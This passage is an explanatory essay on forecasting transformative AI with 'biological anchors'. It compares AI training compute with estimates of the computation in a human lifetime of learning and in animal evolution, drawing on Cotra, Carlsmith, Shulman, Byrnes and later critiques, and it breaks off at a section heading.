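# Compute growth and the orders of magnitude between AI training and biological brains

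## What is being compared, and why it might forecast AI

Training a modern AI system takes an enormous amount of arithmetic, several factors of ten more than it did a decade ago. Researchers have tried to express the information processing in biological brains in the same units. To predict when advanced AI will arrive, some forecasters estimate how much computation went into producing human intelligence, either over one childhood or over the whole history of animal nervous systems, and then work out when an AI developer could afford a comparable amount. This method is usually called "biological anchors", where an anchor is a quantity from biology used as a guess at the computation AI would need.

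### Orders of magnitude, FLOP and FLOP/s

The quantities differ so much in size that forecasters count in orders of magnitude. One order of magnitude is a factor of ten, so a one-metre stride and a thousand-kilometre drive are six orders of magnitude apart. In scientific notation, 1e6 means a 1 followed by six zeros, and 3e6 means three million. The difference between the exponents of two powers of ten is the number of orders of magnitude between them, so 1e25 is two orders of magnitude above 1e23, or a hundred times as large. A doubling is about 0.3 of an order of magnitude, and a tripling is about half of one.

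The unit of computation is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is one addition, subtraction, multiplication or division on numbers that a computer stores in a format akin to scientific notation. FLOP measures a total amount of computation, while FLOP/s, floating-point operations per second, measures a rate. Carlsmith (2020), in *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes*, gives the V100, a graphics chip costing about $10,000, as performing up to 1e14 FLOP/s, and the Fugaku supercomputer, which cost about $1 billion, as performing about 4e17 FLOP/s. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* puts the training of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, at about 1e23 FLOP. At those speeds, a single V100 would need about 32 years to perform that many operations, and Fugaku about three days.

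Training a model also takes far more compute than running it once. Carlsmith mentions an image classifier, EfficientNet-B2, that uses about 1e9 FLOP to decide what one photograph shows. Karnofsky's *Forecasting transformative AI* explains training with photographs of cats and dogs. A neural network (a large web of adjustable numbers, called parameters) starts with random settings. It takes in a photograph and produces a guess, and a training program then nudges the settings towards the right answer. After perhaps a million photographs, the guesses are good. At 1e9 FLOP per photograph, one pass through a million of them takes 1e15 FLOP, before counting the adjustments, so even in this small case training takes at least six orders of magnitude more compute than a single use. Carlsmith's own example of training is AlphaGo Zero, a program by the AI company DeepMind that trained on about five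 million games of Go.

### What counts as transformative AI

The forecasts are about "transformative AI", a term that Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, set out for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation that has since renamed itself Coefficient Giving. Roughly, it means AI that brings about a transition comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution, or a larger one. Since that leaves a lot to judgment, Karnofsky added a more detailed test, which an AI technology can pass in any of three ways:

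- It could do all the work of human scientists, unaided, in developing a technology that goes on to drive such a transition.
- It could do, for about what human workers cost, the tasks that in 2016 made up most full-time jobs in the world or more than half of all wages.
- It could be an AI-centred technology, such as surveillance or autonomous weapons, that becomes the main driver of such a transition itself.

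Ajeya Cotra, who wrote the best-known forecast of this type while an analyst at Open Philanthropy, instead defines transformative AI with a number. In Daniel Filan's interview *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2021), she described it as software that makes economic growth ten times faster, so that the world economy doubles every two and a half years instead of every twenty-five. Annual growth would rise from just under 3% to about 32%. Open Philanthropy published a short note to stress how extreme a change it had in mind, since people also use "transformative technologies" to mean something far milder.

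Karnofsky quotes a definition of artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a machine that could perform any intellectual task a human can. Transformative AI is defined by its effects rather than its abilities, so a system that could read the scientific literature, invent hypotheses and design experiments might qualify even if it were very bad at much of what people do. Karnofsky expects that any AGI would very likely be transformative too, and Cotra describes her term as "slightly broader" than AGI. Neither AGI nor transformative AI requires consciousness or emotions.

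Defining a technology by its effects makes the definition imprecise. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) compared four definitions of transformative AI and judged all of them somewhat ambiguous, and Cotra conceded to Filan that hers lacks concreteness. Nobody can estimate a training cost for an effect such as an industrial revolution, so her forecast uses a stand-in, a single trained model general enough that many copies of it working across the economy would cause the transition. She estimates when the computation to train such a model will become affordable. She allows that transformative AI could arrive sooner, through a collection of specialised systems, or later, if developers have the computation but lack the right data.

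### From a distance to a date

In the 1990s and after, writers such as Hans Moravec and Ray Kurzweil projected when a computer as powerful as a human brain would become cheap. Cotra recalls that these forecasts used price thresholds of $1,000 or $10,000 and predicted AGI between 2010 and 2030. Critics usually objected that a computer fast enough to run the brain's program would be useless without the program. Moravec and Kurzweil knew this and also made arguments about software.

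Estimating the computation needed for training helps quantify the objection. As Carlsmith explains, training turns computation and data into software that nobody would know how to write by hand. An estimate of the computation needed is therefore partly an estimate of how hard the program is to find. Open Philanthropy's two 2020 reports added such an estimate. Carlsmith estimated the brain's speed in FLOP/s, and Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, used that speed, along with other evidence, to estimate the FLOP needed to train a transformative model. Cotra's report grew out of discussions with two technical advisers, Dario Amodei, who later co-founded the AI company Anthropic, and Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher. Carlsmith's began with arguments that Amodei had suggested. Both say that the conclusions are their own.

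The reports had a practical purpose. In 2016 Karnofsky had put the chance of transformative AI within twenty years at 10% or more, based largely on conversations he could not document, and the organisation was directing money accordingly. Cotra wanted to find out whether there was a good case that it would arrive within ten to twenty years. She released her report as a draft and warned in the post announcing it, *Draft report on AI timelines*, that its numbers were "very much in flux".

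In its simplest form the argument is a subtraction followed by a division:

years remaining = (log₁₀ R − log₁₀ C) ÷ g

Here R is the training compute that transformative AI requires, C is the compute of the largest training run so far, and g is the growth rate in orders of magnitude per year. Suppose R were 1e33 FLOP and C were GPT-3's 1e23. The gap of ten orders of magnitude would take ten years to close at one order of magnitude per year, or a century at one per decade. An algorithm that gets equal performance from a tenth of the compute also closes the gap by one order of magnitude. To include such gains, forecasters use effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the gain from better algorithms since some base year.

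The weak point in the forecast is R, the requirement. A thousandfold error in R moves the date by three years if compute grows by one order of magnitude per year, and by thirty years if it grows by one per decade. Even that error would be small here, since Cotra told Filan that her own estimate of R spans about 22 orders of magnitude.

### When nobody knows the requirement

With uncertainty that wide, a single date means little. The argument works better if the requirement is treated as a threshold somewhere in a range. As training compute grows through the range, the chance of reaching the threshold in a given year depends on how much of the range is crossed that year. Carl Shulman, a researcher who works on AI forecasting, posed this as a question in *Carl Shulman (Pt 1)*, an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel: "How quickly are we running through those orders of magnitude?"

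Suppose, as a simplification, that the threshold is equally likely to lie anywhere within a range of ten orders of magnitude, and that the largest training run starts at the bottom of that range. The chance of crossing the threshold in a given year, estimated at the start, is then the number of orders of magnitude by which the largest run grows that year, divided by ten.

| | Growth of one order per year | Growth of one order per decade |
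|---|---|---|
| Chance of crossing in the first year | 10% | 1% |
| Chance of having crossed within five years | 50% | 5% |
| Chance of having crossed within ten years | 100% | 10% |
| Chance of crossing in the sixth year, if it has not happened yet | 20% | just over 1% |

The two columns represent equal ignorance about the threshold. They differ only in how fast compute grows, but this changes the near-term probability by a factor of ten or more. In the last row, five years of fast growth without transformative AI have ruled out half the range. All the probability is now in the other half, so transformative AI is more likely in the next year than it was in the first.

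Now suppose growth is fast for five years and then slows to one order of magnitude per decade. Half of the probability falls in those five years, and the other half is spread over the next fifty, at 1% a year. Someone who believes the present burst of growth is temporary should then think transformative AI is unusually likely during the burst and much less likely in any single year after it, even with no idea where the threshold is.

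The toy case gives each order of magnitude, rather than each FLOP, an equal chance because this better represents the beliefs of someone who does not know even the rough scale of the answer. Giving each FLOP an equal chance would mean being 90% sure that the requirement lies within a factor of ten of the maximum, because the top order of magnitude contains 90% of all the FLOP in the range. Real estimates spread probability less evenly, with more weight on the ranges that some biological quantity makes plausible.

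Karnofsky's summary of Cotra's report applies the same reasoning to a longer period. In the report's projections, the world takes about a century to go from having too little computation to run a human-sized model to having enough to meet even quite conservative estimates of the amount needed. If the amount actually needed is between those two levels, the world reaches it within that century.

*A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines* praises the report as the most useful on the subject but doubts that its arguments should reduce anyone's uncertainty by much. Cotra would probably not object, since she told Filan that people should be very uncertain both before and after reading it. She was arguing against a tendency to split into two camps. One camp held that brain-sized computers were already cheap and AGI could come any day. The other held that current methods would never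 get there, so AGI must be some seventy years off. If the compute requirement could fall anywhere in a long range, and training takes far more computation than running one brain but perhaps not impossibly more, there is reason to put real probability on the decades in between.

### What the argument takes for granted

Both forms need three assumptions: compute is the main bottleneck, biology says something about the requirement, and growth continues.

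The case for compute as the bottleneck is partly historical. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, points out in its guide to Cotra's report that many of the ideas behind today's neural networks are decades old and became competitive only once researchers had enough computation to use them. Performance has also improved fairly regularly as training runs have grown. But Karnofsky notes that researchers also have to set up the task so that the system gets a huge number of tries at it, which is easy for labelling photographs and might be prohibitively hard for original science. His answer is that cheap and plentiful computation would draw money and talent towards any remaining obstacle, with decades to remove it. That answer is reasonable for a forecast that runs to 2100 but much weaker for one about the next five years. According to Epoch AI, Cotra herself thinks that her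 model overstates the chance of a very early arrival because it leaves out some bottlenecks.

The brain shows that some finite amount of computation is enough for general intelligence. Carlsmith compares the reasoning to planning a brick bridge when the only bridge in sight is an old one. If that bridge has 100,000 bricks, then 100,000 bricks are enough for a bridge. A better engineer might need far fewer, but there is no way to tell from the count how many fewer. A worse engineer might need more, and Cotra suspects that AI designers are still the worse engineers. Her examples are cameras, which lag behind eyes on several measures, and solar panels, which convert sunlight better than leaves do but cost far more to make. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, rejected the whole approach, partly because he expected some new method to make the calculations irrelevant. Karnofsky's *Reply to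 Eliezer on Biological Anchors* answers that the argument does not depend on current methods being the ones that succeed. A method that needed less computation would bring the forecast date forward, so on this reading the brain-based figure is an upper limit on the computation required. The limit is loose, since Cotra assigns a 10% probability to the case where all her anchors are far too low.

Forecasts over short periods depend most on the assumption of growth. In the toy case, if growth stopped permanently after four orders of magnitude, the chance of ever reaching the threshold would stay at 40%, however quickly that growth happened. The blogger Nostalgebraist complained that Cotra's model amounted to little more than the belief that Moore's law, the long trend towards denser and cheaper computer chips, would continue indefinitely. Enough growth would eventually meet any requirement.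 Astral Codex Ten replies that continued growth is a background condition like any other, such as no meteor hitting the Earth in the meantime. That comparison is a little too generous, because a meteor strike is improbable, whereas spending on computation has to stop outpacing the economy at some point. The odds of reaching the threshold in the next few years depend on how many orders of magnitude of growth happen before then.

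## How much computation a human lifetime of learning takes

To estimate the computation in a lifetime of learning, Cotra multiplied the brain's speed by the time a person spends learning. She supposed that an intelligent person takes about 1e9 seconds, or 32 years, to get from infancy to peak productivity. At her central estimate of 1e15 FLOP/s for the brain, that gives

1e15 FLOP/s × 1e9 s = 1e24 FLOP

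This figure, called the lifetime anchor, is small by the standards of AI. In 2019, training AlphaStar, a DeepMind program that played the video game StarCraft II, cost roughly $1 million and took about 1e23 FLOP, a tenth of the lifetime anchor.

Nearly all the uncertainty comes from the brain's computing speed, for which plausible estimates range over several orders of magnitude. Counting only the first sixteen years of life would only halve the total, and counting from conception would barely change it.

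| Speed of the brain | Computation in 32 years | A thousand times that |
|---|---|---|
| 1e13 FLOP/s | 1e22 FLOP | 1e25 FLOP |
| 1e15 FLOP/s | 1e24 FLOP | 1e27 FLOP |
| 1e17 FLOP/s | 1e26 FLOP | 1e29 FLOP |

The last column is included because Cotra did not use the raw figure. She thought that even if the human lifetime were the right starting point, the methods of 2020 would probably need about a thousand times as much computation.

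### Why Cotra added three orders of magnitude

Part of her case was that existing models had trained on many human lifetimes of experience and were still nowhere near transformative. GPT-3 trained on 300 billion tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), which would take a person about 100 lifetimes to read at normal speed. OpenAI Five, which played the video game Dota 2, went through about 200 lifetimes of play, and AlphaStar went through 10,000.

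Model size further increases the computation needed for training. Cotra guessed that a transformative model would need to do about ten times as much computation per second as a brain. Models with more parameters also need more training data, so a tenfold increase in size raises training computation roughly a hundredfold.

Cotra also drew on Paul Christiano's comparison of human technologies with their natural counterparts. The technologies tended to be one to three orders of magnitude worse than nature in the energy they use while running, and three to five orders worse in the energy needed to make them. A lifetime of learning seemed to Cotra more like manufacturing than running.

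Babies may be born with some grasp of faces, the structure of language, or the fact that objects have edges. A model has to learn these things from scratch, or its designers have to work out by trial and error how to build them in.

Cotra chose the number 1,000 "somewhat arbitrarily", in her words, rather than calculating it from these considerations. She gave it a standard deviation of about five orders of magnitude, with the longer tail on the high side.

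Even the enlarged budget is tight. A model that runs at 1e16 FLOP/s uses up 1e27 FLOP in 1e11 seconds of experience. That is about as much experience as GPT-3 had, and a far larger model would have to become transformative with no more. Cotra saw two ways this could happen, though she thought both unlikely. The model might need a thousand to ten thousand times less computation per second than a brain and learn from feedback that arrives every few seconds. Or researchers might, within a few years, find a way to train a very large model on far less data than the trends suggest it would need.

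### The efficient-markets cut

She also objected on economic grounds that if 1e24 FLOP were enough, plenty of companies could already have paid for a transformative model, and none had produced one. Even with the extra three orders of magnitude, under the hypothesis there was a good chance that between $30 million and $1 billion would have been enough. The hypothesis also implied that world economic growth could jump from about 3% a year to about 30% without passing through the rates in between.

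Cotra corrected her probabilities to account for this. She set the probability that the requirement was below AlphaStar's 1e23 FLOP to zero and left the probabilities above 1e27 unchanged. Between those values she reduced the correction gradually, so that a requirement of 1e25 kept about half its original probability. The correction removed around 30% of the lifetime hypothesis's probability and moved its median from 1e27 to 1e28 FLOP. She then gave the hypothesis a weight of 5%, citing the correction and the evidence that models need many more examples than people do. She describes the correction as almost a factor of two against the hypothesis, although losing 30% is closer to a factor of 1.4.

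The argument depends on how much companies knew. A firm needs reason to think a training run will work before spending $100 million on it, and in 2020 few firms had one. Steven Byrnes, a physicist who moved into AI safety research, takes this further in *Brain-inspired AGI and the “lifetime anchor”* (2021). He assumes, for the sake of argument, that human intelligence depends on a learning algorithm quite unlike today's neural networks, which people could understand but have not yet discovered. On that assumption, companies' failure to train such a model is no evidence about its cost, because they did not have the algorithm.

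Companies have since spent the money, and their largest training runs have passed the raw figure of 1e24 FLOP by more than two orders of magnitude. The world economy is not growing at 30% a year. So if the brain runs at about 1e15 FLOP/s, the simplest version of the hypothesis is wrong, because a human lifetime's worth of computation is not enough to produce transformative AI with the methods developers have used so far. This is stronger evidence than the efficient-markets cut, which was based on the fact that nobody had tried.

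The lifetime anchor could still be correct. If the brain runs at 1e17 FLOP/s, the raw figure is 1e26 FLOP, which the largest training runs have passed only recently, and a new model takes time to affect growth statistics. Cotra's first median of 1e27 FLOP is within about one order of magnitude of those runs, so developers are only now reaching the range where she thought the hypothesis was most likely to come true. Failures with other algorithms don't count against Byrnes's version, which makes it hard to refute but also of little use for predicting dates until someone finds the right algorithm.

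### Words heard and words read

The gap in data between children and language models has grown since GPT-3. According to *Baby Scale* (Feng, Tan and Frank, 2026), children take in 1e7 to 1e8 words during early development, while modern language models often train on 1e12 to 1e13, which is four to six orders of magnitude more. Reading nonstop at four words a second, a person would need about 2,500 working lifetimes to read 1e13 words.

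*A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon, 2026) cites studies in which children process grammar much as adults do by age five, after hearing about 50 million words.

Since 2023 researchers have competed in the BabyLM challenge to see how much a model can learn from about as many words as a child hears. *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Gul, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026) sets out this year's rules, which limit the two standard tracks to 10 million and 100 million words and add a track for English, Dutch and Chinese. A common test is BLiMP, which has 67,000 pairs of sentences that differ in one point of grammar, such as "the dogs bark" and "the dogs barks". A model passes an item if it gives the correct sentence the higher probability, so guessing scores 50%.

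The best model that Bazin and colleagues reviewed, GPT-BERT, scored 81% after training on 10 million words and 86% after 100 million. Individual people score close to 90%, and a group's majority answer reaches 96%. Models do much worse on constructions that children rarely hear but still master. GPT-2, an older OpenAI model, scored 65% on a test of these after 10 million words. On forming questions, it barely beat chance and improved little with more data.

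Even these scores slightly overstate how well the models learn from limited text, because most of them go through the same text several times. Ten passes over 100 million words means processing a billion. The organisers defended repetition by arguing that people also revisit what they remember, and later capped it at ten passes. Computation has no cap, as *Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers* (2026) points out, so an entrant can use any number of FLOP per word. A BabyLM winner that matched a five-year-old would prove that a model can learn grammar from as many words as a child encounters, but it could still have used far more computation than the child.

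The source of the words seems to matter less than expected. GPT-2 models trained on 4.3 million words of conversation with children got the same BLiMP score as models trained on Wikipedia. Bazin and colleagues take such results as a sign that models and infants learn differently. This fits Byrnes's assumption, but the evidence covers only syntax.

Feng and colleagues trained models on transcripts of recordings from cameras that young children wore at home. A single family's transcripts contained about 142,000 tokens on average, and one version of GPT-2 trained on that much data scored 55% on a simple grammar test. Pooling all twenty families gave 2.8 million tokens and a score of 67%. Even with the pooled data, the models scored at chance on a test of everyday knowledge. But the probabilities they gave to individual words helped predict the age at which children learn those words, so the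 models' learning has something in common with children's.

Word counts leave out much of what a child learns from, such as seeing and handling the things parents point at. The comparison is also unfair because a large model is trained on more law, medicine and computer code than any person could read, and ends up with far more factual knowledge than a five-year-old. The gap of four to six orders of magnitude therefore has more to do with how differently children and models learn than with how much worse the models are.

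The difference in training data is also a poor guide to the difference in computation. GPT-3 had about 100 lifetimes of text and used about 3e23 FLOP (Astral Codex Ten gives a rounder figure of 1e23). A person gets one lifetime and, at 1e15 FLOP/s, uses about three times as much computation. In *Carl Shulman (Pt 1)*, Shulman relates this to Chinchilla scaling, DeepMind's finding about the best balance between model size and data for a fixed amount of computation. By that rule, a model as large as the human brain should have many millions of years of education, far more than a person gets. Shulman still thinks that brains learn more efficiently than current AI, but some of the difference in data comes from the choice to train smaller models for longer.

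### What counts as the brain's training

All of this treats a training run as equivalent to a childhood. Epoch AI's *Grokking bioanchors* notes that the computation that "trained" the brain has no obvious single interpretation, and a newborn's brain is hardly a blank network.

Byrnes defends comparing AI training to childhood learning in an earlier essay, *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*. He compares the human genome to the program code that researchers write, learning within a lifetime to the training run, and an adult's way of thinking to the trained model. He leaves evolution out of the comparison because engineers do its job. He says that people who wanted to build flapping aircraft studied birds and tinkered, rather than breeding machines over thousands of generations.

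He adds a reason why this should hold for learning algorithms in particular. Automated search works well for programs that take little compute to run but are too complicated to write by hand, such as one that recognises lorries in photographs. A learning algorithm, by contrast, can take weeks on a supercomputer to run once, so trying millions of variants is infeasible, and it rests on a few general principles that a person can understand.

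Others want to count evolution as well. Roodman (2021), in *Comments on Ajeya Cotra’s draft report on AI timelines*, proposes a two-stage model of AI training, in which one stage tunes the settings of the learning process across many lifetimes. The idea has some basis in neuroscience. Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* describes a proposal that evolution equipped the brain with many specific cost functions, signals that measure how well a region of the cortex is performing, so that each animal learns what it needs. On this view, an infant is born with cost functions that evolved over millions of generations.

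The genome cannot hold much of what an adult knows. Cotra puts the genome's size at 750 megabytes, or 6 billion bits, while Byrnes, in *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, estimates that a brain learns up to about 100 billion bits. But the genome's size does not show how much computation evolution needed to produce it, because even a short set of instructions can take a very long search to find.

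Childhood seems a better comparison than evolution for estimating the compute of a single training run, because a new model starts from code that researchers have already written, much as a baby starts from a genome. Evolution corresponds to the decades of research behind that code, including the failed experiments. If people can do that research by thinking, most of the work adds nothing to the FLOP count. But the lifetime figure is far too low if they have to search blindly for something evolution found, since that search would itself take computation.

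Byrnes also thinks Cotra's extra factor of a thousand is partly double counting. Cotra adds it because artefacts are generally worse than nature, but Carlsmith's estimate already includes the inefficiency of translating the brain into operations on a chip. Byrnes calculates that a chip-based brain running at 1e15 FLOP/s would draw about 200 kilowatts, four orders of magnitude more than the real brain's 20 watts. He expects the true factor to be below one, since engineers who understood what a circuit does could skip the simulation. For example, one line of code containing a sine function could replace a ring of thirty neurons that produces a rhythm.

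The objection is effective against the comparison with manufactured goods, but much less so against the data. Carlsmith estimates the computation needed to run a brain for a second, but not how much a model learns in that second. Byrnes avoids this problem by assuming an algorithm that learns as a brain does, which nobody has.

### Bigger brains and longer childhoods

If learning within a lifetime is the brain's training, a lifetime in another species is a smaller training run. Shulman compares humans with chimpanzees. Humans have brains more than three times as large and a longer childhood in which to learn, which he likens to training a bigger model for longer.

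Shulman relies on the neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel, who dissolves brains and counts the cell nuclei to find how many neurons each contained. She found that across many mammals, neuron numbers and the sizes of brain regions change in regular ways as brains get bigger, and she describes the human brain as a scaled-up primate brain. He thinks this makes it less likely that human intelligence depended on some rare extra invention.

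The human brain is about three times the size of a chimpanzee's. If human childhood were also twice as long, a child's brain would do about six times as much computation while growing up, a difference of less than one order of magnitude. AI developers have increased training compute by that much many times over. But another tenfold increase may not produce a jump in AI ability like the one between apes and humans. Shulman attributes much of that jump to language and teaching, which let people learn more from each year of childhood and keep what earlier generations worked out. Isolated groups could lose that knowledge, as the Tasmanians lost some of their fishing techniques. Whales have very large brains and no technology, and Shulman puts the correlation between brain size and cognitive ability among living people at only 0.25 to 0.3.

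Shulman also suggests that high death rates kept other animals from evolving longer periods of learning. If a small mammal with a 50% chance of dying every three months spent thirty months learning instead of three, only about one in a thousand would live to use what it had learned. By contrast, an AI developer can do ten times as much training for roughly ten times the cost.

Cotra used other species as a rough check on her framework, which implied that the models of 2020 should be much less capable than mice and only somewhat more capable than bees. She thought this "not obviously inconsistent" with what people saw. The check is weak because GPT-3 could write a passable paragraph, which no mouse can do, but could not find its way across a field, as a bee can. The ranking also depends on the measure used, since GPT-3's training took only about half an order of magnitude less computation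 than a human lifetime.

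## How much computation evolution took

Cotra estimated the computation evolution took to produce the human brain by adding up the activity of every nervous system from the first animals with neurons to modern humans. Her total, called the evolution anchor, is 1e41 FLOP, seventeen orders of magnitude more than the lifetime anchor.

She used it as a guess at how much computation it would take to train transformative AI if developers' methods turn out no better than natural selection. Training might then have to start from something as crude as a few dozen randomly connected nerve cells and find everything else, including how to learn a new skill from a handful of examples.

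### Seconds, worms and synapses

Cotra's calculation multiplies a length of time, a number of animals and the computing speed of each animal. Animals split off from other complex life about 600 million years ago. Nearly all of them have neurons, so the first nervous systems probably date from around then. That was about 2e16 seconds ago, which Cotra rounds to 1e16. She assumes 1e21 animals are alive at any moment, the middle of an estimated range of 1e20 to 1e22 for nematodes, a group of mostly tiny worms. One much-studied nematode, *C. elegans*, has about 7,500 synapses (junctions between nerve cells). She assumes each worm performs 1e4 FLOP/s, slightly more than one operation per synapse per second.

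1e16 s × 1e21 animals × 1e4 FLOP/s = 1e41 FLOP

Using worms to represent the whole animal kingdom is fairly reasonable. Today's nematodes together perform about 1e25 FLOP/s. Seven billion people, at 1e15 FLOP/s each, perform slightly less, 7e24, and for almost all of the past 600 million years there were no people. Tiny animals have probably been about as common throughout that period as they are now, so the average ancestor was a small creature with very few neurons.

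Because the factors multiply, an error in any one of them carries straight through to the total.

| Change to the calculation | Total |
|---|---|
| Neurons are a billion years old (3e16 seconds) | 3e41 FLOP |
| 1e20 worms alive at a time | 1e40 FLOP |
| 1e22 worms alive at a time | 1e42 FLOP |
| Ten operations per synapse per second | about 8e41 FLOP |
| Today's human population present throughout | about 2e41 FLOP |

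None of these changes moves the total by more than one order of magnitude, which is small for this subject. Cotra was much less certain than the table suggests. She gave the hypothesis a distribution with a standard deviation of about five orders of magnitude and a longer tail on the low side. She also says she spent less time on this anchor than on any other.

Astral Codex Ten's retelling of Cotra's report puts the evolution anchor at 1e45 FLOP, four orders of magnitude above the report's own figure. Ege Erdil, an AI researcher, also got 1e45 FLOP in a separate calculation that started from sunlight instead of worms.

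### Counting neurons and sunlight

In *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (2012), Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom estimated the number of neurons in all living animals. They started with 1e19 insects and assumed each had 1e5 neurons, as a fruit fly does. This was deliberately high, since most small insects may have only a few thousand. They then multiplied by ten to account for all other animals, for a total of 1e25 neurons.

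The computation needed to simulate a neuron depends on how detailed the simulation is. A simple model takes about 1,000 FLOP/s. Models that summarise whole groups of neurons might take a few FLOP/s per neuron, while a model that follows electrical activity through many parts of a cell could take 1e10 FLOP/s. Shulman and Bostrom concluded that a computer replaying a billion years of evolution in one year would have to run at 1e31 to 1e44 FLOP/s.

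Those speeds, sustained for a year, add up to between 3e38 and 3e51 FLOP. The low end looks like a mistake, because 1e25 neurons at 1 FLOP/s each for a billion years come to 3e41. The simple neuron model gives 3e44. Cotra's figure is therefore near the bottom of what these inputs support, and most of the difference comes from the choice of neuron model, for which the fossil record provides no evidence.

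Erdil estimated evolution's computation from the Earth's energy budget, about 4e24 joules a year, rather than from neurons. Landauer's principle, a law of physics, sets the minimum energy a computer must use to erase one bit of information. Together, the energy budget and this minimum cap the computation that could have happened on Earth. Erdil then lowered the cap because real systems use far more energy than this minimum and most sunlight doesn't contribute to evolution. The resulting estimate was 1e45 FLOP over a billion years.

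Janvi Ahuja and Victoria Schmidt reworked this calculation during a mentorship programme in 2023. Their paper, *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, replaced the Landauer limit with the efficiency of a person. They calculated how many FLOP a human performs per joule, first using the whole body's energy use and then using only the brain's. An average joule of sunlight surely produces less computation than that, because much sunlight is reflected into space or warms the air. Treating all the sunlight as if it had powered people should therefore give an upper bound. This bound was 2e40 FLOP using the whole body's energy and 6e40 using the brain's. Their best guesses were about three orders of magnitude lower.

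Both bounds are just below 1e41, in apparent agreement with Cotra's figure, but multiplying the inputs described in the report does not produce them. A brain that runs at 1e15 FLOP/s on 20 watts performs 5e13 FLOP per joule. At that rate, a billion years of the Earth's energy budget would yield 2e47 FLOP, more than six orders of magnitude above the published bound. The spreadsheet behind the bound must include a further large reduction that the written report does not explain.

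Ahuja and Schmidt published the work as a draft and warned that it might not be fully fact-checked. They called the conversion of evolution into FLOP "very weird" and possibly flawed from the start. Their efficiency figure also depends on the brain's speed, and they noted that published estimates of that speed range from 1e12 to 7e21 FLOP/s. Their result therefore adds little independent support to the 1e41 FLOP estimate.

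### Where a designed search could save

The worms in Cotra's estimate perform 1e23 FLOP, the amount used to train AlphaStar, in a hundredth of a second. Cotra points out that if AI training were only as efficient as evolution, AlphaStar should have been about as capable as the earliest animals with neurons, which were probably tiny and jellyfish-like. Ahuja and Schmidt make the same comparison with GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4's training took 2.1e25 FLOP. That equals about two seconds of ancestral computation, so by the same reasoning GPT-4 would be about as capable as an unusually capable nematode. The largest training runs so far equal less than two minutes of ancestral computation.

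These comparisons make the machines look somewhat better than they are. AlphaStar plays only one game, and GPT-4 learned from text that people wrote, so it started with some of the results of evolution without repeating the search. But developers will still have that text when they train the next model, so a forecast can assume that training won't have to repeat that part of the search.

A good part of the rest comes from how neural networks learn. A mutation is tested only by whether the animal carrying it survives, and that single result depends on the animal's whole genome. In gradient descent, the standard way to train a neural network, each step calculates which direction of change would reduce the error for every parameter, even in a model with a billion of them. Marius Hobbhahn, an AI safety researcher whose criticism Ahuja and Schmidt summarise, considered evolutionary search so inefficient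 by comparison that he wanted to cut the anchor's weight from 10% to 3%.

Even a developer who copied natural selection could do it with less computation than evolution used. The number of worms alive depends on how much food there is, and Cotra thinks it was probably far larger than an efficient search would need. Survival is also a noisy test, since a flood drowns quick learners and slow ones alike. A developer could instead test directly for the abilities that matter.

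Shulman and Bostrom add that natural selection mostly acted on traits other than intelligence. Much of it went into contests between immune systems and parasites. Large brains use a lot of energy and take a long time to mature, so selection often worked against them. The same fatal mutations also kept recurring. Shulman and Bostrom think that avoiding such waste could save 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude, and see no good basis for choosing between those numbers. The largest saving cannot apply to Cotra's total, because it would leave 1e16 FLOP, about ten times what a small image classifier uses to classify a million photographs. A saving of ten orders would leave 1e31 FLOP, which is within her range of estimates for training a brain-sized neural network.

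Cotra agreed that developers could improve on evolution, but she left the centre of her distribution at 1e41 because she suspected that her count was too low in other ways. It leaves out whatever cells did before there were neurons, and for the simplest animals, simulating the DNA might take more computation than simulating the nerves. She also didn't want the evolution hypothesis, which assumes a search worse than gradient descent, to require less computation than her hypotheses that assume gradient descent. The 1e41 figure therefore rests partly on her count and partly on her decision to treat two corrections of unknown size as cancelling out.

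### The world around the neurons

A bigger omission is everything outside the nervous system. A worm's neurons respond to soil, food and other worms, so a simulation of the neurons needs a source for those signals. Nuño Sempere, a forecaster, objected that Cotra had counted the computation needed to simulate the brains but not the world they lived in. Jennifer Lin raised the same problem in a review of the report and added that bodies would need simulating too, since selection acts on what an animal does with its senses and muscles.

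Estimates of the missing computation differ by more than 30 orders of magnitude. Ahuja and Schmidt took two of Sempere's examples. A computer that can run the video game Minecraft performs up to about 5e11 FLOP/s, and one that ran a detailed simulation of the atmosphere performed about 4e13. Running either for the whole of evolutionary time would take less than 1e30 FLOP, which is negligible compared with 1e41. A blogger called Meandering Moose instead proposed simulating every atom in every organism and its surroundings. Even at one FLOP per atom per second, which is surely far too low, the estimate came to 1e60 FLOP.

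The computation needed to simulate the environment depends mostly on how much detail each animal needs. Suppose the environment gets as much computation as the brains, 1e25 FLOP/s. Spread over the Earth's surface, that is equivalent to about four computers running Minecraft on every plot of 10 metres by 10 metres, which might be enough for a world of large animals. Divided among the worms, it is only 1e4 FLOP/s each. If every worm needed its own computer running Minecraft, the total would rise from 1e41 to 5e48 FLOP.

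Shulman and Bostrom had anticipated the objection and thought it unlikely that a faithful copy of nature would be the best place to evolve intelligence. AI programs already learned in bare settings, such as simple games and symbolic mathematics, that took very little computation to simulate. A purpose-built environment could reward abstract reasoning without requiring the fast reflexes and sharp eyesight that real animals needed. Robots could learn in the real world without any simulation, but only in real time, so repeating the important stages of evolution might take them millions of years.

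Experience since 2012 mostly favours this reply. Language models learn from stored text, and reading a file takes almost no computation compared with running the model. But the reply changes the argument. The evolution anchor was persuasive as an upper bound because evolution did produce human intelligence. Nobody has shown that a simplified world that takes little computation to simulate would do so. Ahuja and Schmidt spent about fifteen hours trying to define the least detailed world that would be enough. They gave up partly because any answer would replace what happened with a guess about what might have been sufficient.

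### Why observers always find that intelligence evolved

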